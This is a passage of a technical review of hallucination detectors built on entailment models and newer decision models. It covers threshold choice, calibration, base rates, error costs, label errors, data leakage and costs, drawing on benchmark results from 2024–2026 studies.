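| Falsesum | 71.9 | 73.5 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| TrueTeacher | 79.4 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Adding ANLI helped in nine of the ten cases, though once by only 0.1 points. It raised T5-11B's score by 7.6 points with FactCC but only 1.2 with TrueTeacher, which suggests that entailment data matters less as the task data improves. Most of the benefit with FactCC and Falsesum came on BBC articles, where ANLI seems to limit the damage from training on a single newspaper's style.

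The comparison probably understates the value of entailment data, because the original T5 models had already been trained on MNLI. But the versions with ANLI also had more training examples overall. Gekhman and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on one after the other, so the results don't show whether the order matters.

Wang and colleagues tested the order more directly by training RoBERTa and DeBERTa on their cleaned mixture, starting either from the plain pretrained model or from one already trained on NLI. The scores are ROC AUC averaged over three benchmarks.

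| Model | NLI training only | Mixture only | NLI training, then mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 71.6 | 84.1 | 83.8 |
| DeBERTa | 82.1 | 83.6 | 86.0 |

Training on NLI first raised DeBERTa's score by 2.4 points and made no difference to RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the NLI-trained DeBERTa was a much better detector before training on the mixture. The mixture also contains NLI datasets, so even the models in the middle column were trained on entailment data. The result therefore shows only whether a separate NLI stage beforehand helps.

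NLI-trained versions of DeBERTa are free to download, so starting from one is a sensible default. A developer who has several thousand good examples should also train plain DeBERTa once, because the NLI training may add nothing.

### What the competitions add

Two shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same data, show how NLI models perform with human labels. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, which had 4,000 outputs from models that translate, paraphrase or define words. Five annotators judged whether a reference text supported each output. In one of the two tracks, teams also knew which model had written the output.

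In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two detectors on the 1,000 labelled development examples. One was a multilingual DeBERTa trained on NLI. The other was a public detector from the company Vectara, already trained on NLI and then on summaries labelled for consistency.

| Detector | Accuracy, known models | Accuracy, unknown models |
|---|---|---|
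| Organizers' baseline (prompted Mistral-7B) | 74.5% | 69.7% |
| NLI model, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Vectara's detector, fine-tuned | 79.5% | 77.8% |
| Best team | 81.3% | 84.7% |

The extra stage may explain the difference of about 2.5 points, but the models also differed in their NLI data, and one was multilingual. Grigoriadou and colleagues don't report either model's test results before fine-tuning, so it is also unclear how much the 1,000 examples helped. They trained the NLI model to label every hallucination a contradiction, so its labels no longer distinguish unsupported additions from real conflicts.

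Five SHROOM teams reported relying on NLI data or models. One of them won the track in which the models were known, while another scored about 50% in both tracks, no better than guessing. Using an NLI model evidently does not guarantee a good score. Differences near the top are also hard to interpret, because the annotators split three to two on about 30% of the items. A system that guessed on those items and got all the others right would score 85%, almost exactly the best result.

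In the 2025 SciHal task, teams labelled claims from scientific answers as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable, given the abstracts that the answer cited. In *From RAG to Reality* (2025), Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov fine-tuned several NLI-trained encoders on the task's data. Their best, a DeBERTa-v3-large model trained on five NLI datasets, came fourth with an F1 score of 0.58. Two versions of ModernBERT, a newer encoder, scored 0.56 and 0.57, and Qwen3 8B, prompted with a few examples, scored 0.45. All the encoders had been trained on NLI data, so comparing their scores doesn't show what that training contributed.

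The same DeBERTa model had scored 0.75 on claims held back from the training set. More than half of the training data were claims on which a language model and an expert had agreed, whereas the test claims had been through more rounds of review and were harder. A developer who evaluates a detector only on claims like the training examples could easily overestimate its performance by this much.

Fine-tuning also did not stop the model from confusing neutral with entailment. The model labelled 29 of the 89 unverifiable held-out claims as entailed. It also accepted a claim that all water sources are probably contaminated with antibiotics at harmful levels, although the cited abstracts reported contamination only in engineered aquatic environments.

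## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A detector that ranks claims well can still classify them poorly if its threshold is badly placed. An NLI model is trained on entailment pairs, so 0.5 may no longer be the right threshold when the sources are longer and the claims are machine-written.

The table uses results from *MiniCheck* to show how much the choice of threshold matters. It compares balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at a fixed threshold of 0.5 with balanced accuracy at thresholds chosen for each of the ten datasets on separate validation data.

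| Detector | Fixed threshold | Tuned thresholds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, 21,000 ANLI examples only | 59.9% | 69.1% | 9.2 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | 71.3% | 9.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 70.4% | 2.5 |
| T5-11B, six NLI datasets | 61.0% | 62.9% | 1.9 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the ANLI-only model trails MiniCheck's Flan-T5 by 14.8 points. Tuning each model's threshold cuts the gap to 6.0 points, so more than half of it came from the ANLI-only model's poorly placed threshold. Tuning also puts SummaC-Conv ahead of SummaC-ZS, which scored clearly higher at the fixed threshold. T5-11B gains little from tuning, so its main problem on these datasets is that it ranks claims badly.

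Tuning the threshold does not always improve results. It lowered the score of MiniCheck's Flan-T5 on four of the ten datasets, by up to 0.8 points, because the best threshold for the validation data was not quite the best for the test data. Most detectors output values close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55 tends to do little, and a useful threshold may be 0.05 or 0.98.

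### One threshold, different mistakes

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five detectors on the validation split of LLM-AggreFact, which it divided into 14 datasets. These are some of its results for MiniCheck's Flan-T5, all at a threshold of 0.5.

| Claims | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 59.3% | 10.0% | 65.3% |
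| Summaries of recent news | 43.4% | 8.9% | 73.8% |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 22.4% | 12.7% | 82.4% |
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | 9.8% | 48.7% | 70.7% |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 9.1% | 50.5% | 70.2% |

The same model with the same threshold misses most of the errors in CNN/Daily Mail summaries and rejects about half of the correct sentences from Wikipedia. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference because it averages the accuracy on correct and incorrect sentences. A higher threshold would catch more errors in the summaries, while a lower one would reject fewer correct sentences from Wikipedia.

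Thresholds sometimes transfer between datasets. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) chose the threshold with the best F1 score on one dataset and applied it to another. For methods that score individual claims, this lowered F1 by at most 0.028. But a threshold chosen for one scoring method often worked badly for another, and thresholds for similarity scores worked very badly on entailment scores. The comparison covers only two datasets, which may be more alike than news summaries and Wikipedia sentences, so it doesn't show when to expect a threshold to transfer.

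### Calibration

A threshold of 0.5 would have a clear meaning if the scores were calibrated. The source would then support 80% of the claims that score 0.8 and half of those that score 0.5. To measure how far a detector departs from this, researchers sort the claims into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{average score}_b - \text{share supported}_b \rvert$$

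Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a group's average score is 0.9 but the source supports only 60% of its claims, the group's gap is 0.3.

The NLI detector tested in *HalluScan* was poorly calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.368, and 74% of its scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0, regardless of the label. Yet *HalluScan* describes the entailment probability as "a calibrated measure of factual support" in its survey of earlier methods. The study covers only 600 responses from small models, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

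Good calibration on a mixture of datasets can also hide poor calibration on the individual datasets. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model trained to return calibrated probabilities, on benchmarks for hallucination and nine other kinds of AI failure. Jev is not an NLI-trained model, but it has the same difficulty with thresholds. It ranked examples well, with a median ROC AUC of 88.6. Its calibration error was 0.047 on all the benchmarks combined, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. Jev overestimated the failure rate on some benchmarks and underestimated it on others, and these errors partly cancelled out when the benchmarks were combined.

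The share of supported claims, or base rate, affects calibration even if the claims themselves are of the same kind. Suppose a detector is calibrated on data where the source supports half of the claims, and a developer then uses it on a system where the source supports 95%. The odds that a claim is supported rise by a factor of 19:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{0.95/0.05}{0.50/0.50}$$

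A claim with a score of 0.5 now has a 95% chance of being supported, so flagging it would usually be a mistake.

Developers can recalibrate a detector by fitting a curve that converts its scores into more accurate probabilities. If the curve always rises, the ranking stays the same, so recalibration affects the verdicts only as moving the threshold would. Recalibration can't help when the model is confidently wrong. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) gives examples from DeBERTa models that check scientific claims against cited papers. Calibration corrected the verdict on a claim that stretched results from selected robot tasks to diverse real-world domains, but not on a claim that attributed one machine-learning method's mechanism to a different system. The second claim shared so much wording with the source that the model was highly confident the source supported it.

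### The cost of each mistake

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose 5% of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the faithful responses. It would flag 135 responses, of which only 40, or about 30%, would contain a hallucination.

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 50 | 40 |
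| Faithful | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are correct, although the detector's balanced accuracy is 85%. On a test set with equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Developers therefore can't estimate their reviewers' workload from a benchmark with a different base rate. The share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% to 77% across the test sets in LLM-AggreFact, and the hallucination rate in *HalluScan* varied 37-fold between subject areas.

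Whether 95 false alarms are too many depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Suppose a lower threshold would catch only 60% of the hallucinations but flag only 2% of the faithful responses, giving 20 misses instead of 10 and 19 false alarms instead of 95. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold is better, with a weighted total of 119 instead of 145. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the original threshold is better, with 295 instead of 419. Balanced accuracy is higher at the original threshold in both cases (85% against 79%) because it ignores how bad each error is and how common hallucinations are.

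With calibrated scores, the best threshold follows directly from the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is supported, $c_m$ the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Passing the claim has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_m$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $p\,c_f$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p < \frac{c_m}{c_m + c_f}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.9. If the scores are uncalibrated, the developer has to try several thresholds on labelled data and choose the one whose mistakes do the least harm overall.

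### Responses with many claims

False alarms accumulate when a detector checks each claim separately and flags the response if any claim fails. As another illustration, take a faithful response with ten claims and a 5% false-alarm rate for each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

so the detector flags the response 40% of the time. To bring this down to 5%, the rate for each claim would have to be about 0.5%. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since claims from the same response share a source and a style. False alarms would then tend to occur together, and fewer faithful responses would be affected.

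Godbole and Jia found a similar accumulation in six language models' summaries of interviews. Annotators marked 19% to 20% of the sentences as unsupported, depending on the model, and 38% to 49% of the summaries contained at least one such sentence. MiniCheck's RoBERTa flagged 30% to 36% of the sentences and 59% to 79% of the summaries. GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same balanced accuracy on individual sentences but flagged only 6% to 13% of the sentences and 19% to 27% of the summaries. If users will see verdicts on whole responses, the developer should therefore set and test the threshold on whole responses.

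### A procedure

A developer can choose and test a threshold in six steps:

1. Collect responses from the system that the detector will monitor, along with their sources, and have people label them.
2. Decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.
3. Divide the labelled data into two parts, keeping all responses to the same question or source together.
4. On the first part, choose the threshold with the lowest total cost at the expected base rate.
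5. Apply that threshold unchanged to the second part, and record the misses, the false alarms and the share of flags that are right.
6. Label a new sample and repeat the test whenever the generator, its instructions or the kind of source changes. A new detector needs a new threshold.

A random sample is best for estimating the base rate, but it may contain few hallucinations. At a rate of 5%, 200 responses would contain about ten. If the detector catches eight of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 95%. Labelling extra low-scoring responses adds more examples, but the developer then has to give them less weight when calculating the results.

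*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* used 1,000 examples per task to set thresholds and another 2,000 to test them. For each task, Faujdar and Kadvani chose the threshold that maximized the share of hallucinations caught minus the share of faithful responses flagged, which also maximizes balanced accuracy. On question answering, their NLI detector caught 62.5% of hallucinations, and 86.5% of its flags were correct. On dialogue, it caught 78.1%, but only 60.0% of its flags were correct. Setting a separate threshold for each task evidently doesn't produce the same balance of missed hallucinations and false flags. About half of the examples were hallucinated, so the share of correct flags would be much lower in a system that rarely hallucinates.

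Even a few labelled examples can help set the threshold. Guo and colleagues raised Jev's median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793 by fitting each benchmark's threshold on ten labelled examples. The score fell by 0.025 on the benchmarks with the best-checked labels, so ten examples are a minimum and more would be better.

If catching hallucinations matters most, the developer can set the threshold from labelled hallucinations alone. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) does this with conformal calibration, a method that guarantees an average catch rate. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled hallucinations and wants to catch 95% of new ones. The developer sets the threshold at the fifth-highest entailment score among the 99, and the detector flags any response that scores at or below it. A new hallucination is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 100th when added to the 99, so it has at most a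 5% chance of ranking in the top five and escaping detection.

The guarantee holds only if new hallucinations resemble the labelled ones, which may stop being true when the generator changes. It also doesn't limit false alarms. If hallucinations and faithful responses have similar scores, the detector may have to flag nearly every response to catch 95% of hallucinations.

### Estimating a hallucination rate

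Operators also use detectors to estimate how often a generator hallucinates, which may require a different threshold. Godbole and Jia tested such estimates with MiniCheck 7B, a larger version of MiniCheck, on four parts of the RAGTruth dataset. They set the threshold using responses from one generator, then estimated the hallucination rates of five others. The table shows the average error of those estimates in percentage points.

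| Responses | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the labelled rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse than leaving it at 0.5. When most claims are supported, a threshold can improve balanced accuracy by catching more of the few unsupported claims, even if it adds many false alarms, which inflate the estimate. Choosing the threshold to match the labelled rate worked much better, and that threshold carried over fairly well to the other generators. However, the worst estimate for texts written from Yelp data was still off by 13 points, so the threshold is worth rechecking when the generator changes.

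Another approach is to correct the count afterwards. If a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 10% of faithful responses, a true rate $r$ produces a flagged share of $0.8r + 0.1(1-r)$. In the earlier illustration, the detector flagged 13.5% of responses, and solving for $r$ recovers the true rate:

$$r = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four parts of RAGTruth, because it depends on knowing the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate accurately. It did especially badly when Godbole and Jia measured those rates on the generator that hallucinated least, since that generator provided few unsupported claims to estimate from. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the average error rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points.

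### Detectors that disagree, and biases they share

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck 7B both averaged about 77% balanced accuracy, but they often flagged different claims. On five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one detector were flagged by both. A developer who uses only one detector to study a generator's errors may therefore miss some of them.

Detectors can agree and still be wrong, because they can share weaknesses. All five detectors had trouble with unsupported claims that copied much of the source's wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also tended to reject supported claims that heavily reworded the source. NLI models from 2019 were misled by shared words in a similar way, and neither newer models nor training on synthetic errors has removed the problem.

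Splitting the source into chunks makes the detector more likely to wrongly flag claims that combine distant passages. When Godbole and Jia limited MiniCheck 7B to chunks of 500 tokens, the share of supported WiCE claims it flagged rose from 15.7% to 35.7%. A random test sample may contain few claims that combine distant passages, so it is worth adding some on purpose, along with claims that copy the source closely and claims that reword it.

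Detectors can also mislead a developer who is choosing between generators. For 26% of the generator pairs in the eight datasets with enough generators to compare, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about whether the two differed significantly. MiniCheck 7B was wrong for 20%. In these cases, the detector either found a false difference or missed a real one. No detector significantly favored the worse of two generators.

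### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some apparent detector errors are errors in the test labels. For *TRUE*, the researchers checked three groups of examples by hand:

| Examples | Checked | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All three best methods failed | 80 | 35 |
| One or two of the three failed | 100 | 27 |
| Random sample | 100 | 10 |

If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will score only about 90% accuracy. The wrong labels are concentrated among the hard examples that separate one good detector from another, so a lead of a point or two may not show that one detector is better.

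Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such problems in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Four large language models (LLMs) judged every example and explained their verdicts. When a model disagreed with the human label, three LLM judges checked its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness. The researchers then examined the 344 examples whose reasoning passed all three checks. They found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were clear model errors.

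The ambiguous examples fell into four main types:

- Missing or indirect context (38%), such as a claim that gives a person's full name when the document doesn't.
- Unclear wording (30%), where a term or sentence has several reasonable readings.
- Outside knowledge (20%), such as whether the "Red Devils" in a football story are Manchester United.
- Numerical precision (10%), such as whether "1000" is an acceptable version of "1000.3".

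Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck 7B fell from second of nine to fifth, behind three reasoning models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored higher than all four on the ambiguous examples alone, where Seo and colleagues kept the original labels.

The selection method probably exaggerates this change. Seo and colleagues examined only examples where a large language model disagreed with the label, so every correction favored at least one such model. Wrong labels that the models agreed with stayed in the data. The researchers left the four models used for selection out of the ranking, but other large language models may well make similar judgments. They also warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full datasets, because they had already filtered out many unverifiable claims and balanced the labels.

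A developer can still audit a test set with little effort by checking cases where the detector and the label disagree. Guo and colleagues examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the label and found faults that changed the labels in three benchmarks. The audit should also include some random cases where the detector and the label agree, to avoid correcting the data only in the detector's favor. Reporting ambiguous claims separately is better than forcing each one into a class.

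### Leakage between training and test data

A test overstates a detector's ability if the detector was trained on the test examples or close variants of them. The overlap may not be obvious from the datasets' names. SummaC, for example, was trained on VitaminC, which includes FEVER examples.

Synthetic training data can leak information about a test set in less obvious ways. Some of the Wikipedia claims used to generate MiniCheck's training documents came from WiCE, which is also one of its ten test datasets. Even if no test claim appears in the training data, the detector was trained on claims in the same style, so its WiCE score is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar text.

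Random splits can also leak information between the two halves, because several claims may come from the same answer and several models may answer the same question. *MiniCheck* had to split four datasets itself, and kept all responses to the same query in the same half. Duplicate claims can cause leaks too. Seo and colleagues found some in CoverBench, a benchmark of complex claims, only in the final stage of cleaning. Searching for shared sources and nearly identical claims before splitting the data prevents both problems. A private sample from the monitored system is safer still, since public test sets may also have been in a language model's pretraining data.

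### Other languages and specialist subjects

Most of the evidence on these detectors is in English. *TRUE* covers only English text, and MiniCheck's training data are entirely English. Flan-T5 had some multilingual training, but *MiniCheck* had no human-labelled errors from language models in other languages to test it on. A multilingual model can return a confident score for a Spanish source, but the score may not be accurate. Even the multilingual training data that Gekhman and colleagues added did not help in every language. An operator needs a labelled sample and probably a separate threshold for each language. A translated test set can reveal some problems early, but it will miss errors that occur only in text originally written in that language.

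A detector that does well on news can do poorly on specialist material. Seo and colleagues measured MiniCheck 7B by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. It scored 82.0 on the examples from LLM-AggreFact but only 59.3 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. If the model can't interpret the tables, moving the threshold is unlikely to close this gap.

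On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from experts in 32 fields, MiniCheck's Flan-T5 had a balanced accuracy of 59.0%, and tuning the threshold lowered it to 58.6%. GPT-4 scored 59.2%. Difficult subject matter may explain these low scores, but labelling errors may also contribute. Seo and colleagues started with 50 ExpertQA examples labelled unsupported, and had 29 after correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases. A developer should have someone who knows the subject check a sample of the labels before replacing a detector that scores near chance on specialist text.

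## Choosing between a small detector and a large language model

In 2024, *MiniCheck* reported that a detector with 770 million parameters nearly matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims in LLM-AggreFact cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. The difference mattered because a single response can need many checks. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

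That comparison is now out of date, partly because GPT-4 is old and partly because several companies released decision models in 2026. These models, such as Jev, choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

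The leaderboard now includes an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, so the table also gives averages over the original ten. All figures are balanced accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Eleven datasets | Original ten | CNN/Daily Mail | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% | 78.4% | 67.6% | 87.1% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% | 78.2% | 67.3% | 85.8% |
| Jev 1.13 | Not published | 78.7% | 77.9% | 67.2% | 83.9% |
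| GPT-4 (2024) | Not published | – | 75.3% | 66.7% | 80.4% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 (2024) | 770 million | – | 74.7% | 69.9% | 72.2% |

MiniCheck's Flan-T5 trails the best decision model by less than four points on the original ten datasets. It is far behind on Wikipedia sentences but ahead on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. That lead is uncertain because the test set has only 57 unsupported claims, and each one changes balanced accuracy by almost a point.

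Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6%, while two decision models given the same instruction scored 78.7% and 77.8%. The frontier model caught more of the unsupported claims (79.5% against about 67%), but the decision models passed more of the supported ones (89% against 80%). Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines all three models and do not disclose which models it uses, so nobody else can repeat the test.

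*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found a similar pattern. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Jev and OpenAI's gpt-6-astra were statistically tied in accuracy, although gpt-6-astra cost 187 times as much. Jev marked 23.2% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 14.1% for gpt-6-astra.

### Equal accuracy on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a dataset in which six language models used supplied sources to answer questions, summarize news and write texts from structured data. Annotators marked every passage that conflicted with the source or added information that was not in it. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used 2,675 RAGTruth test responses, of which 943 contain a hallucination. They gave five decision models and gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the same definition of a hallucination and asked each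 for a verdict without an explanation.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Cost of all 2,675 | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 | 0.34 |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 | 2.00 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 | 0.28 |
| d1 | 75.8% | 41% | 7% | $0.18 | 0.32 |
| Clef | 68.2% | 60% | 3% | $1.09 | 0.62 |
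| gpt-6-luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $0.44 | 0.26 |

These decision models may not have been trained on NLI, and Perplexity Decider has 27 billion parameters, about 76 times as many as RoBERTa-large. The results therefore show what cheap models that return only a verdict can do, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa or T5 might do worse.

The top three models are equally accurate but would create very different amounts of work. Hobbs and Hinson quote hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models on a summarization leaderboard run by the company Vectara. The next table applies the error rates from RAGTruth to 1,000 responses, assuming that 10% contain hallucinations.

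| Model | Hallucinations missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 32 | 29 | 70% |
| Jev | 21 | 130 | 38% |
| gpt-6-sol | 6 | 259 | 27% |

Compared with Perplexity Decider, gpt-6-sol catches 26 more hallucinations and raises 230 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. When two detectors have the same balanced accuracy, this break-even ratio equals the number of faithful responses per hallucinated one, here 900 to 100, so a miss has to be worse to justify the stricter detector when hallucinations are rarer.

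At this scale, the fee hardly matters compared with the reviewer's time. Checking 1,000 responses costs about $4.10 with gpt-6-sol and $0.03 with Perplexity Decider, but if a reviewer needs one minute per false alarm, the 230 extra false alarms take almost four hours to review.

All these figures use a threshold of 0.5. A developer could make Perplexity Decider stricter by changing its threshold, and might then get a better balance than either model gives here. Adjusting gpt-6-sol is harder because its probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1. Across the five types of hallucination in the study, 88% of its verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

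### Where the large model keeps a lead

The tie on RAGTruth depends on the mix of responses. Liu and colleagues also report balanced accuracy by task and by the model that generated the response.

| Responses | Perplexity Decider | Jev | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| News summaries | 72% | 74% | 82% |
| Texts from structured data | 86% | 82% | 79% |
| Written by Llama 2 | 85% | 82% | 78% |
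| Written by Mistral-7B | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 54% | 66% | 80% |

Perplexity Decider is barely better than guessing on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These were the strongest generators in the dataset, so the last row is probably the best guide to performance on text from current models, though it may be based on few hallucinations. Operators checking text from a recent frontier model shouldn't rely on the overall tie.

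Responses with few errors are part of the problem. Perplexity Decider caught 96% of the responses with three or more marked passages but only 57% of those with one, while gpt-6-sol caught 99% and 91%. Of the responses whose errors annotators had all classed as subtle, Perplexity Decider caught 42% and gpt-6-sol caught 78%.

The large model also did better at finding logical contradictions, where a text conflicts with itself instead of with a source. On 1,646 documents and reasoning chains, gpt-6-sol scored 77.1%, Perplexity Decider 73.3% and Jev 69.0%. An NLI model is poorly suited to this task because it would have to compare every pair of sentences, and a text of 20 sentences has 190 pairs.

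Perplexity Decider caught 91% of contradictions created by inserting a sentence into the document, and gpt-6-sol caught 93%. When the contradictory sentence replaced an existing one, the rates fell to 32% and 53%. The conflict may be less direct in these cases because the original sentence is gone. Every model had difficulty with the reasoning chains, where Perplexity Decider scored slightly higher than gpt-6-sol (67.2% against 65.2%).

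### NLI detectors under the same conditions

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) provides more direct evidence on NLI-derived detectors. Bouke scored the same sentences with a plain DeBERTa NLI model, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a 14-billion-parameter LLM judge. The table gives the ROC AUC of each detector's best version on part of RAGTruth, meeting summaries from TofuEval, and RAGBench, a set of short answers to questions.

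| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on NLI, source in chunks | 72.1 | 72.7 | 63.6 |
| Context sensitivity | 74.5 | 70.0 | 60.3 |
| AlignScore | 79.1 | 78.3 | 65.0 |
| MiniCheck | 83.1 | 78.8 | 64.7 |
| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 85.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |

On RAGTruth, MiniCheck scores 11 points higher than the plain NLI model, and the judge scores only two points higher than MiniCheck while using 28 times as much computation. For this kind of text, further training on generation errors is more worthwhile than a larger model. On the meeting summaries, however, the judge scores nine points higher than MiniCheck. Every method performed poorly on RAGBench, where Bouke had to truncate the source in about a quarter of the cases.

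Context sensitivity, the method the study proposes, needs no labelled data to produce its score. A language model calculates how likely each sentence of the response is with the source in its input, and again without it. If $a_t$ is the log probability of the sentence's token number $t$ with the source and $b_t$ the same without it, the score is the average difference over all $n$ tokens:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t - b_t)$$

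Suppose a sentence has an average log probability of −1.0 with the source and −2.5 without it. The gap of 1.5 suggests that the sentence depends on the source. An invented sentence might score −1.8 and −1.9, a gap of only 0.1. But a supported sentence can also have a small gap if it is already likely without the source, as a well-known fact might be. This may explain the weak result on short answers.

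With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, context sensitivity reached 71.7 on RAGTruth using 1/47 of the judge's computation. MiniCheck scores 11 points higher with less than twice that computation, so context sensitivity makes most sense where no suitable trained detector exists. It can also improve a weak detector. Adding its measurements to the plain NLI model raised ROC AUC from 72.1 to 79.3, but adding them to the judge or the best version of MiniCheck brought no clear gain.

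*HalluScan* seems much less favorable to NLI, but it tests factuality rather than faithfulness, because its labels record whether small models answered questions correctly. Its DeBERTa NLI detector had a ROC AUC of 58.4, compared with 68.8 for asking the generator to rate its own claims and 51.0 for an LLM judge. The judge's result is weak evidence about frontier models, since every language model in the study ran on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card.

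### Marking words instead of sentences

In one RAGTruth example, the source reports that three alleged attackers were killed. The response says, "Four alleged attackers were killed, but their affiliation remains unclear." A sentence-level detector can only flag the whole sentence, while a word-level detector can mark only "Four".

LettuceDetect is a detector of this second type, which generally has a classification layer that gives each token of the response a probability of being unsupported. Training such a model requires text in which annotators have marked the exact words that are wrong. LettuceDetect's developers trained it on RAGTruth, which has these marks. Its RAGTruth scores therefore come from tasks and generators it saw in training, so Bouke left it out of the comparison.

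Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, check each fragment of a response with a fine-tuned version of AlignScore, an entailment-style encoder. They trace which parts of the input most influenced the fragment and give the encoder those parts as evidence. They classify the response as hallucinated if the share of flagged fragments exceeds a chosen limit. This method selects evidence by its influence on the generator rather than by similar wording, but it requires access to the generator's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

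### The case for a small detector

Low cost is a weaker reason to choose a small detector than it was in 2024, because a developer no longer has to run a small model to get cheap verdicts. MiniCheck's $0.24 is about $0.02 per 1,000 claims, and Perplexity Decider's fee is about $0.03 per 1,000 responses, though the comparison is rough because the items differ in length. The saving over a large model is still substantial at high volume. Checking a million responses a day would cost about $4,100 a day with gpt-6-sol and $34 with Perplexity Decider.

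Privacy is a stronger argument for a small detector. A hospital or law firm may not be allowed to send its records to another company. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of MiniCheck's Flan-T5 take up about 1.5 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary computer, while a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 gigabytes. An organization with the hardware can also run a larger open model privately, such as Qwen3-32B, which scores 77.6% on LLM-AggreFact according to *HalluGuard* (2025).

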